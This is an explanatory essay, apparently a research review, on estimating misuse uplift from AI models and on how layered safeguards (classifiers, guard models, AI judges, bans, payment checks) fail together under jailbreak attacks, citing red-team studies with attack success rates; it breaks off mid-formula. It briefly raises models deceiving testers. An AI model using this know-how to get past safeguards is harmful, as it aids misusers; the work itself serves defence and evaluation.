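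The curve for the assistant with safeguards comes from the red team's results. Suppose a misuser needs answers to *r* requests and can make *Q* requests an hour when nothing gets in the way, so the work takes *r*/*Q* hours. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*) hours, then

*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

The misuser gets equally far but takes longer, so the curve shifts to the right. Uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

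This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that their number is fixed, and that misusers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. It also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long the work takes. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but think a developer can choose inputs cautiously enough to compensate. They call the calculation a toy model and give its example settings on an interactive website rather than in the paper.

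### A worked example

Suppose 100 people a year seriously attempt some harmful task. Ninety would persist for 100 hours, nine for 300 hours and one for 1,000 hours. Anyone who persists long enough to finish succeeds with probability 0.05. The task takes 800 hours without AI and 250 hours with an unguarded assistant, and safeguards add 200 hours. These numbers and those in later variations on this example are illustrative.

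| Situation | Hours needed | People who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 800 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Unguarded assistant | 250 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 450 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Same assistant after a public jailbreak | 270 | 10 | 0.5 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.45 expected successes a year, and the safeguards remove all of that increase. The guarded assistant still saves a misuser 350 hours compared with working alone, but this adds no successes because nobody in the example would give up between 450 and 800 hours.

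In the last row, somebody publishes a jailbreak that cuts the added time from 200 hours to 20. The nine people who would persist for 300 hours can now finish, and expected successes return to 0.5. If each success does 1,000 units of harm, the jailbreak adds 450 units a year for as long as it works.

### Choosing a risk threshold

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer needs a threshold for expected harm per year, which Clymer and colleagues call *T*. It can be measured in units such as deaths or money. If *T* is 100 units, the developer in the example could release the assistant with its safeguards but not without them.

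According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers usually set thresholds by naming a level of capability that triggers extra precautions, and use that level as a proxy for risk. Such thresholds can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising to act when a model gives "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift is material. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse thresholds on expected harm so that outsiders can compare companies. It applies the idea to cyber and biological risk, but finds the biological evidence too thin to support a number.

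A threshold for added harm also depends on the baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers use different ones. Suppose an open-weight model already lets people finish the task in 270 hours. The same ten people could then finish with or without the developer's assistant, even if it had no safeguards. The developer could remove its safeguards and truthfully report no uplift. If every company did this, each would cite the others' models as the reason its own made no difference. A developer should therefore report total risk as well as uplift, and calculate uplift both with and without rival models in the baseline.

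Expected harm can also hide differences that people care about. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected harm as one certain death. Those who want "red lines" for AI would treat some outcomes as intolerable in themselves. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this approach partly to arms control and humanitarian law. A developer could accommodate this view by setting a separate limit on the probability of the worst outcomes.

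### Looking one month ahead

A model below the threshold today may rise above it later, because jailbreaks can spread quickly. Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer forecast risk one month ahead, a period they acknowledge is arbitrary, and promise to correct a dangerous deployment within that month. The correction could be a repair or, in an extreme case, restricted access to the assistant.

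The paper simulates a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards to check whether a month is short enough. Misusers start their attempts at random times, and a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day. The simulation calculates each misuser's progress, finds the point on the unguarded curve that represents the same progress, and continues from there. With the paper's example settings, risk takes three months to rise above the threshold.

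The same method works for the example above. Someone who has spent 75 hours on a task that takes 450 hours with safeguards has done a sixth of it. After the jailbreak, the other five-sixths takes 225 hours, so this person finishes at exactly 300 hours. Anyone in the 300-hour group who had already spent more than 75 hours will give up before finishing. The jailbreak therefore produces no extra successes until at least 225 hours of further work. (The person who would persist for 1,000 hours merely finishes sooner.)

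A misuser who works 20 hours a week takes about 11 weeks to put in 225 hours, so a developer that responds within a month will act well before they finish. A misuser who works 60 hours a week takes only 26 days, so a month is too long. The developer therefore needs to estimate how many hours a week misusers work as well as how many hours they will spend in total. Clymer and colleagues warn that the approach fails for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, and leave those as an open problem.

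### What the safety case has to claim

The uplift estimate is one part of a safety case, in which the developer claims that the assistant does not raise a class of risk above *T*. This claim depends on several narrower ones.

| Claim | Evidence in the paper's example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can push risk above *T* only by helping novices along one route | Experts' reading of capability tests | Skilled groups gain more than novices do |
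| Red-team tests do not overstate the safeguards | Testers are more skilled than novices and have good incentives | Testers lose interest sooner than misusers |
| The developer has not overestimated the time that bans cost misusers | A separate test, plus expert judgement about illegal methods | Stolen accounts become cheap |
| The model does not understate risk now or over the next month | Expert judgement of the inputs and assumptions | News of a jailbreak attracts more misusers |
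| The developer will correct problems within a month | Written policies | Repairs fail and managers won't restrict access |
| Safeguards will stay in place | Written policies, and no outsider seems likely to remove them | Somebody steals the model's weights |

The developer must also argue that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues doubt that current models could reliably deceive their testers or would have any reason to help novices cause this kind of harm. That judgement could become outdated as models improve.

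The promise to act within a month must also be credible, and a written policy is weak evidence that managers will restrict access to a popular assistant. Clymer and colleagues recommend drills before release, which would at least show whether staff can make the changes in time.

The first claim in the table also limits the safety case to novices with small budgets, so a developer could prove every claim about them and still face a serious risk from a well-funded gang. The developer would need a separate argument for each type of misuser who could do serious harm.

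### Testing the estimate

Since most of the inputs are uncertain, the developer should find out which ones matter. Sensitivity analysis does this by changing the inputs and seeing how the result changes. The simplest version changes one input at a time.

| Change | No assistant | Unguarded assistant | With safeguards | Uplift with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
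| Chance of success doubles to 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The nine people would persist for 500 hours | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| The task takes 90 hours with an unguarded assistant | 0.05 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| The task takes 1,200 hours without AI | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Doubling the chance of success doubles every risk but leaves the uplift at zero. Persistence matters much more, because if the nine people would persist for 500 hours instead of 300, the safeguards prevent nothing. In the fourth row, a better model makes the same safeguards inadequate, because 200 extra hours no longer bring the total above 300. A developer should therefore rerun the calculation for each new model, even if the safeguards have not changed.

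A small change in an input can also cause a large change in the result. In the original example, safeguards that add 50 hours don't reduce the uplift at all, but one more hour removes all of it. Between 51 and 550 hours, further friction makes no difference. Beyond 550, misusers would do better to work without the assistant. A developer that applied the formula without allowing for this could calculate a negative uplift, which would wrongly imply that the assistant's safeguards can stop someone from working alone.

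Some of these abrupt changes occur only because the example assumes that nine people would give up after exactly the same number of hours. If their limits are instead spread evenly between 100 and 500 hours, with the same average of 300, expected successes are 0.33 with the unguarded assistant and 0.11 with safeguards. The safeguards then prevent only half as many successes as before, and each hour of effort they add reduces expected successes slightly.

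Ranges matter for the added time too. If the safeguards add 200 hours for 80% of the year and 20 hours for the rest, while a jailbreak is circulating, the average is 164 hours. Putting that average into the original example gives 0.05 expected successes. Calculating the two periods separately gives 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14, almost three times as many. (This ignores the delay before misusers can benefit from the jailbreak.)

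For a decision, the plausible changes that matter most are those that would alter the choice of defence. Clymer and colleagues note that the model can also represent defences outside the AI system, such as more secure infrastructure, which reduce the chance of success or the damage from it. Suppose the developer must choose between safeguards that add 200 hours and an outside defence that cuts the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.02. With the outside defence alone, ten people finish the task and expected successes are 0.2. With the safeguards alone, expected successes are 0.05, so the safeguards are better unless a public jailbreak is usable for more than a third of the year.

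Doubling the original chance of success, or the harm from each success, would not change this choice as long as the outside defence still cut the chance by 60%. The developer would learn more from measuring how long jailbreaks stay usable and how long misusers persist. The level of harm still matters in deciding whether to release the assistant at all.

### Inputs that change together

Changing one input at a time can miss the largest risks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that an individual or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with a given level of education, the share with the laboratory skill, the share who could avoid being stopped, the share who would try, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow.

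He estimates the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without AI help, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He then imagines an AI system that raises laboratory success by ten percentage points among people with science degrees and also helps with planning. Without further safeguards, the chance rises to about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to almost 13%, and expected yearly deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000.

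When Righetti raised only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10%, estimated deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only the share of them willing to try, to one in a million, the estimate stayed below 33,000. With both changes, it exceeded 100,000. The two inputs could well rise together, because people may be more willing to try something once it becomes easier. Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed, even after a jailbreak becomes public, so they could underestimate the harm a jailbreak causes.

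It also matters which average a developer reports. Righetti's figure of 2,000 deaths is a median, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. If the estimate is roughly lognormal, as products of uncertain quantities often are, its mean is about four times the median. A threshold based on expected harm requires the mean, so a developer that compared the median with *T* could approve a system that should have failed.

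### A comparison with cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader model with less detail about safeguards. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. It then estimates how each factor would change if attackers used AI with a given score on two tests of cyber skill.

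AI available in late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, sometimes mainly by bringing in more attackers and sometimes mainly by making each attack more effective. Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, represent everything the assistant does as a change in the time needed.

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so their estimates leave out safeguards. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains such access. A single factor would work badly in the example with 100 people, because the safeguards stop all nine people in the 300-hour group and have no effect on the person who would persist for 1,000 hours. Combining the approaches would be better, with a separate time-based estimate of access for each type of attacker.

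The cyber study also shows that the result can depend on how estimates are collected. Nine human experts gave estimates for one ransomware scenario, and a language model playing several expert roles gave them for all nine scenarios. For the shared scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

In two scenarios, including espionage by the most capable attackers, AI appeared to reduce risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that current tools would hinder such attackers. But the model's ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages even where it predicted little real change. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

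### When guesses drive the result

Critics can fairly object that such models turn guesses into precise-looking numbers. Nobody has counted the people who would spend 300 hours trying to cause a catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that uncertain data and the unwritten skills of laboratory work make it hard to set a credible baseline for biological risk. Righetti points to two analysts of nuclear terrorism who used similar models and reached very different conclusions.

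Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. An expert who calls a risk "serious" and one who calls it "manageable" may mean the same thing, but if one expects nine people to persist for 300 hours and the other expects 90 people to do so, they know they disagree about how many people will persist.

This is a good reason to build the model, but a weaker reason to rely on its output. Eleven experts and forecasters reviewed Righetti's estimates, and their median answers were close to his. Their agreement is less reassuring because they had read a draft containing his numbers and reasoning before giving their own. Even after reading the same draft, some gave ranges that did not overlap.

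Experiments can check some of the guesses. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks, with or without access to language models. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access would complete all three, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with access. People chosen for their forecasting record were the most accurate, with a median of 16%.

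The trial's percentages come from four successes in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The models dated from mid-2025, so newer ones might help more, but the forecasters overestimated the effect of even those same models. After learning the result, they lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.2%, because that risk depends on much more than novices' laboratory skills.

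Developers cannot fully make up for poor guesses by being cautious. A developer that doubles each of five inputs to be safe, then multiplies them, gets an estimate 32 times too high if the original guesses were right. Clymer and colleagues worry that overcautious evaluations would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. It is usually better to keep a realistic range for each input and apply caution once, when setting the threshold.

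### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives an uplift estimate, whether inside the company or at a regulator, could start with these questions.

- Which misusers and which routes to harm does the estimate exclude, and who is responsible for those?
- What would people use if this assistant did not exist? The answer should name particular models and dates.
- Is the main figure a mean, a median or a deliberately pessimistic bound?
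- Which inputs came from measurements and which from judgement? Did the experts see anyone else's numbers before giving their own?
- Do the trials behind the estimate resemble real misuse? *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that their results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt.
- How much would the added time have to fall before the result crossed the threshold, and has any red-teamer come close to that?
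- Which inputs would probably get worse together after a public jailbreak?
- How long did the developer take to repair the last serious jailbreak, and who has the authority to restrict access if the next repair fails?
- What did the previous version of the model predict about events that have since happened, such as the number of jailbreaks a bounty would find?
- What evidence would make the developer withdraw the assistant, and did it write this down before seeing the results?

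## Combining layers of defence

The uplift model treats a developer's safeguards as a single block that adds some number of hours to a misuser's work. But most developers run several layers, and each new one costs money and blocks some legitimate requests. Whether another layer is worth adding depends on how many attacks it would stop that the existing layers miss, which testing each layer separately does not measure.

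Safety engineers often picture defence-in-depth as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much it matters whether layers fail together, using the example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail on the same occasions, in which case nine of the layers add nothing. The paper is about aligning AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse.

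### The joint miss rate

Suppose two layers examine the same attacks. The first misses a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of them and the second misses a share *p*<sub>2</sub>. Let *b*<sub>1</sub> be 1 when the first layer misses an attack and 0 when it stops one, and define *b*<sub>2</sub> in the same way for the second layer. Then *b*<sub>1</sub> has mean *p*<sub>1</sub> and variance *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>).

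The product *b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which means that the joint miss rate equals *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> plus the covariance. The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Substituting gives

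joint miss rate = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

The table applies the formula to two layers that each miss 20% of attacks (an illustrative rate). The last column assumes that a misuser's attempts are independent.

| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Share of the first layer's misses that the second stops | Average attempts per success |
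|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 80% | 25 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 60% | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 40% | 8.3 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0% | 5 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer prevents half as many misses as it would if the two layers were independent. It still cuts the miss rate from 20% to 12%, so correlation alone is not a reason to reject it. Suppose the developer faces 1,000 misuse attempts a month, each of which does 10 units of harm if it succeeds, and the second layer would wrongly block 1,000 legitimate requests a month at a loss of 1 unit each. The layer prevents 1,600(1 − *ρ*) units of harm a month, so it is worth having if the correlation is below 0.375.

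A low correlation can also be misleading when one layer is much stronger than the other. Suppose one layer misses 5% of attacks and the other misses 50%, including every attack the first one misses. The weaker layer then adds nothing, yet the correlation between their misses is only about 0.23, the highest value possible with those miss rates. Counting the attacks that get past both layers is safer.

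### How false refusals accumulate

If any layer can block a request, a legitimate user has to get past all of them. Seven independent layers that each block 1% of legitimate requests would together block 6.8%. For two layers with false refusal rates *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, the combined rate is *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> minus the share of legitimate requests that both would block.

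Correlation between two layers' false refusals lowers their combined false refusal rate. If each layer wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests, the combined rate is 9.75% when the layers are independent and 7.4% when their false refusals have a correlation of 0.5. Ideally, two layers would miss different attacks but wrongly block the same legitimate requests. A layer that works in an unusual way may miss different attacks, but it may also block legitimate requests from a new group of users.

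### Why layers fail together

Software engineers faced this problem before AI safeguards existed. In multiversion programming, separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 and found that it did not hold (recounted in Yang 2026, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*). A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had shown that separately written programs tend to fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others.

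The same thing can happen with safeguards. Suppose a fifth of attacks are hard to detect, and each of two layers misses 60% of the hard ones and 10% of the rest. Each layer then misses 20% of attacks overall. Even if the layers fail independently on any given attack, 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 8% of attacks get past both, twice the 4% found by multiplying the overall miss rates. The correlation between the layers' failures is 0.25.

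Misusers make the problem worse because they can choose their attacks. If they learn which ones are hard to detect and use only those, the joint miss rate in this example rises to 36%. In 2004, Littlewood and Strigini extended the work on redundant software to security, with an adversary as the common cause of failure. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) argues that the older models assume a fixed distribution of inputs, which does not hold when an opponent can look for weaknesses that the layers share.

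Layers can also fail for the same reason. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, note that the same input may fool two classifiers built from the same model family, and that neither may be able to read Telugu typed in Latin letters. They also point out that some attacks are visible to only one layer. In their illustrative model, every request for a document the user has no right to see gets past the refusal training and both classifiers, but a permission check on the document stops 98% of these requests.

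### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how safeguards overlap by applying seven of them to Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a small, older open-weight model that refuses relatively few harmful requests. They used 100 harmful requests and ran their main automated attack three times, each from a different random starting point. The attack adapted to each safeguard separately.

Two of the safeguards are filters that look for unusual text. Two are probes that read the model's activations, one at an early layer and one midway through. Another is a fixed instruction that encourages the model to refuse. A voting method runs several slightly altered copies of a request and returns an answer from the majority. The last is a guard model, a separate 8-billion-parameter network that judges both the request and the answer.

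The first two columns of figures show how often each attack succeeded. The last column shows how many of 100 harmless requests went unanswered. These requests resemble the harmful ones, so a smaller share of ordinary requests would go unanswered.

| Safeguard | Main attack | Second attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
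| Text-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Fixed instruction | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Voting method | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| All seven | 2% | – | 83% |

The guard model cut the main attack's success rate from 0.74 to 0.03. The voting method helped a little, and the other five defences made no measurable difference.

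The second attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the main attack, but it got past the guard model 19% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that about 81% of attempts failed against the guard. However, 78% failed with no safeguards at all, so the guard made little difference. The second attack succeeded least often against the fixed instruction, which was useless against the main attack.

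A developer that tested only one attack would therefore choose the wrong layers for the other. If misusers can use whichever attack works better, the guard model's worst result is 19% and the fixed instruction's is 75%. The guard is then the better choice for a developer that can have only one. The study did not try the second attack on all seven together. Each row comes from a separate search for successful prompts, so small differences between rows mean little.

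### Three ways to measure overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is the overlap between the sets of harmful requests that an attacker can get answered despite each safeguard, when the attacker may write a different prompt for each safeguard. The second is co-failure, in which two safeguards miss the same prompt. The third is the attacker's success rate against all the safeguards running together. Of the three, only co-failure belongs in the joint-miss formula. Measuring what an adaptive attacker can achieve against the combined safeguards requires attacking them together.

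To measure the overlap in harmful requests, the researchers recorded which of the 100 requests the main attack got answered despite each safeguard, then calculated the correlation for every pair of safeguards. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs without the guard model, which looks like evidence that those safeguards share blind spots.

But the attack produced much the same pattern without safeguards. Its three runs against the bare model succeeded on similar sets of requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation than this, but by at most 0.026, while the three correlations between undefended runs differed by as much as 0.094. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

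The correlations between safeguards were far above zero, so this result does not show that the safeguards are independent. The study found no excess correlation beyond what the attack produces by itself, so it could not attribute the overlap to any particular pair. With 100 requests, the typical confidence interval for a pair was 0.34 wide, so the study could have missed a real excess. The cause of the overlap matters little to a developer choosing which safeguards to install, because requests that easily get past both are a problem whatever the cause.

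The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less. The guard stopped almost everything in the main attack, so it had too few misses for any pattern to be visible. The low correlations therefore don't show that it complements the others especially well.

To measure co-failure, the researchers collected 800 successful or near-successful prompts from all the searches and ran each past every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on the unprotected model's answers. The text-anomaly filter blocked seven prompts, the middle probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in such comparisons, since otherwise two inactive safeguards can look like two that share a subtle flaw.

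For the third measurement, the researchers attacked the whole stack. The success rate against all seven safeguards was 2.3%, compared with 3% against the guard model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers then removed the guard and attacked the other six together. They expected a success rate of 47%, the share of requests on which all six had failed when attacked separately, but the actual rate was 57%. The best of the six had allowed 65% by itself, so combining them helped, but by less than half as much as predicted. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

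False refusals also exceeded the prediction. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, but the full stack refused 83. It refused 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself because some safeguards change the input that others receive. It also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless requests that sound risky. Compared with the guard model alone, the full stack raised false refusals on the first set from 26% to 83% without measurably improving security.

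On Llama-2-7b-chat, a similarly small model that refuses much more readily, the full stack stopped all 300 attempts but also refused all the harmless requests. Without the guard, the other six defences allowed 6.3% of attacks, more than the predicted 1.3%. Most of the remaining comparisons showed little, because attacks on that model seldom succeeded in the first place.

The study's numbers don't show how a leading commercial system would perform, because its classifiers may be much better and its developer would not accept such high refusal rates. The study also covers only single-message attacks. More generally, multiplying or intersecting results from separate tests can make a stack of defences look both safer and less annoying than it is.

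### Grader error

These rates depend on a grader, a language model that labels each answer as harmful or not. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the grader the same answer twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time, so they graded each distinct answer five times and took the majority verdict.

The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader from another developer judged 167 of these harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have made most safeguards look seven to nine percentage points better than they were.

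One of the researchers then read 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The researcher agreed with the grader on 79% of a small sample of answers where its five votes had been unanimous, but on only 56% of those where the votes had been split. Overall, the grader labelled as harmful 69% of the answers that the researcher considered harmful. The grader probably does better on typical answers, because the 618 answers included a large share of difficult cases. The researcher may also have misjudged some answers.

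Using the human's labels instead raised attack success rates by up to six points, and no pair of safeguards then had a higher correlation than the bare model. Errors of that size cannot explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two safeguards with rates of 72% and 75%.

Grader errors matter most when a safeguard is very good. Suppose a stack lets through 1% of attacks, and a grader wrongly marks 3% of safe answers as harmful. The measured rate would be about 4%, and most of it would be false alarms. A developer comparing strong stacks should have people read every answer the grader marks as harmful.

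### Written rules and AI judges

A natural way to reduce co-failure is to combine layers that work differently. Yang tested this with 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. The correct response was to block 560 of them. One layer was a set of 174 written rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The other four layers were chat models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

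The rules missed 13.4% of those 560 actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, they would both have missed about 1.4% of the actions, close to the actual 1.3%, or seven actions. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their failures were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions.

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would give the same protection. If *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, this number is ln *P* / ln *g*. For the two judges, it is about 1.3. When a request for human review counted as a miss, every pair of judges was equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, while the rules and a judge were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, overlapped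 with the others about as much as Anthropic's models overlapped with one another.

One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to human review, so its miss rate depends on how these referrals are counted. It missed 1.4% of the actions if they count as caught, and 9.8% if they count as missed because nobody is available to review them. Yang reports five conclusions that changed depending on how these referrals were counted.

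A layer's accuracy alone was a poor guide to its value. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but every group of three judges had already caught all the extra dangerous actions these rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions but caught a few that three judges had let through.

The correlations between the rules and the judges were close to zero, but the confidence intervals were too wide to pass the test Yang had specified for independence. Independence would not make the rules effective either. They missed 53% of actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which they were not designed to cover.

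The rules and most of the test actions came from Yang's own project, so results from elsewhere are especially useful. On another team's collection of risky commands, the rules and judges each missed most cases. The pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. None of the tests included an attacker who adapted to the layers. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judges to catch it.

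### Arranging the layers

Developers can let either of two layers block a request (a veto), or have the first layer flag suspicious requests and let only the second block them (escalation). Anthropic's newer classifiers use escalation. The table compares the two arrangements for hypothetical layers that each miss 20% of attacks and flag 5% of legitimate requests.

| Arrangement | Correlation | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
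|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 0 | 4% | 9.75% |
| Veto | 0.5 | 12% | 7.4% |
| Escalation | 0 | 36% | 0.25% |
| Escalation | 0.5 | 28% | 2.6% |

Escalation reverses the effect of correlation because an attack now succeeds if *either* layer misses it. The first layer must therefore miss very few attacks, but it can raise many false alarms. Suppose it misses 2% of attacks and flags 20% of legitimate requests, and the second layer is unchanged. If the layers are independent, together they would miss 21.6% of attacks and block 1% of legitimate requests. The expensive second layer would examine only about a fifth of legitimate traffic.

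When each layer has a veto, the order of the layers doesn't affect which requests get blocked, provided that every layer examines the same text. The developer can therefore run the cheapest layer first. The saving is limited, because most traffic is legitimate and has to go through every layer anyway.

The order of the layers can affect the result if a layer changes the request or the answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed put the lightweight filters first, then the guard model, and then the two safeguards that alter how the model generates its answer. They warn that the same seven safeguards in another order would be a different system. The order can also change what an attacker can learn from a refusal (see the next section).

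### Bans and payment checks

Layers outside the model are promising because they examine something other than the text. A cleverly worded prompt won't get a misuser past a payment check. But the two kinds of layer could still fail together, because a stolen card might pass the check, and people who can get stolen cards may also be better at finding or buying jailbreaks.

Bans are less independent of the other layers than they look, because a developer usually bans an account after another layer has flagged it. If a jailbreak gets past the classifier unnoticed, nothing goes on the account's record and no ban follows. The developer could make bans more independent by also basing them on other evidence, such as payment records or links to banned accounts.

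Bans and payment checks can be much more useful together than apart. Suppose a classifier blocks each of a misuser's attempts with probability 0.8, and the developer bans the account after the third blocked attempt. The chance that the first three attempts all fail is 0.512, so each account gives the misuser a 49% chance of at least one success. On average, the misuser needs about two accounts to succeed once.

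Banning an account does little if a new one takes only a minute to open. If a payment check adds five hours per account but there are no bans, the misuser spends five hours once and can then make unlimited attempts. With both the check and bans, the misuser needs about ten hours for the first success and more for later ones. (All these numbers are illustrative.) A customer wrongly refused by a payment check loses the whole service, not just one answer.

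### Choosing and testing a stack

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, propose a way to narrow down the many possible combinations of defences. They start with 19 attacks and keep the strongest of each kind, giving competing attacks the same number of queries. They then discard defences that degrade ordinary answers too much, test the rest against the chosen attacks, and combine the best ones from different stages. In their tests, no single defence was best in every case.

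Their score averages the reduction in attack success across attacks, which can hide a serious gap. A stack that stops four attacks completely and does nothing about a fifth scores 80%, but a misuser will use the fifth. A developer could adapt the procedure as follows.

1. Attack the unprotected model in several ways and give it a sample of ordinary requests. If attacks rarely succeed, or the model already refuses most harmless requests, comparisons between layers will reveal little.
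2. For each type of misuser, list which layers could notice the attack at all. Give priority to attacks that only one layer can see.
3. Test each candidate alone. Drop those that stop nothing, and those whose false refusals would be unacceptable even without other layers.
4. For each remaining candidate, count the attacks it stops that the current stack misses, and the legitimate requests it blocks that the current stack allows. Choose the candidate with the best balance of harm prevented against losses to users, then count again, because every addition changes what is left to catch.
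5. Choose between a veto and escalation for each pair of layers. Put cheap layers early, and try more than one order if any layer changes the text.
6. Have people who know the design attack the whole stack with at least two very different methods, and plan for the worse result. Include the time needed to replace banned accounts and pass payment checks.
7. Remove one layer at a time and repeat the attack. Small improvements take large tests to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 3% to 2%, the developer needs about 3,800 independent attempts on each version.
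8. Have people check a sample of the grader's verdicts, and record which model version answered each request. In Yang's study, a different version from the one he had requested answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches. Repeat the test whenever a layer, the model or the attacks change.

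## Defending within a single conversation

Most of the tests described so far score one request at a time. In a real conversation, a misuser reads each reply before deciding what to ask next, and a request that looks harmless alone may be a step towards a harmful one. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks, found that multi-turn conversations exposed more weaknesses in models than single prompts did. Game theorists can model such a conversation as a game whose moves are prompts and replies.

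### A game of prompts and replies

Han and Zhu (2025), in *A Dynamic Stackelberg Game Framework for Agentic AI Defense Against LLM Jailbreaking*, model a conversation between an attacker and a defender, which is the language model with its safeguards. The attacker opens with a prompt. The defender can answer it, refuse it, or redirect the conversation, for example by answering a safer question on the same subject. The attacker sees the reply and sends another prompt, and this continues for a fixed number of rounds.

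| Outcome | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 1 | −1 |
| Safe interaction | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked | −1 | 1 |

Although the attacker sends the first prompt, the defender leads in every round. It chooses a reply knowing the conversation so far, and the attacker chooses the next prompt after seeing that reply. Let *h* be the conversation so far, let BR(*a*) be the attacker's best follow-up to the reply *a*, and let *v*<sub>*t*</sub> be the defender's payoff from playing as well as possible after round *t*. Then

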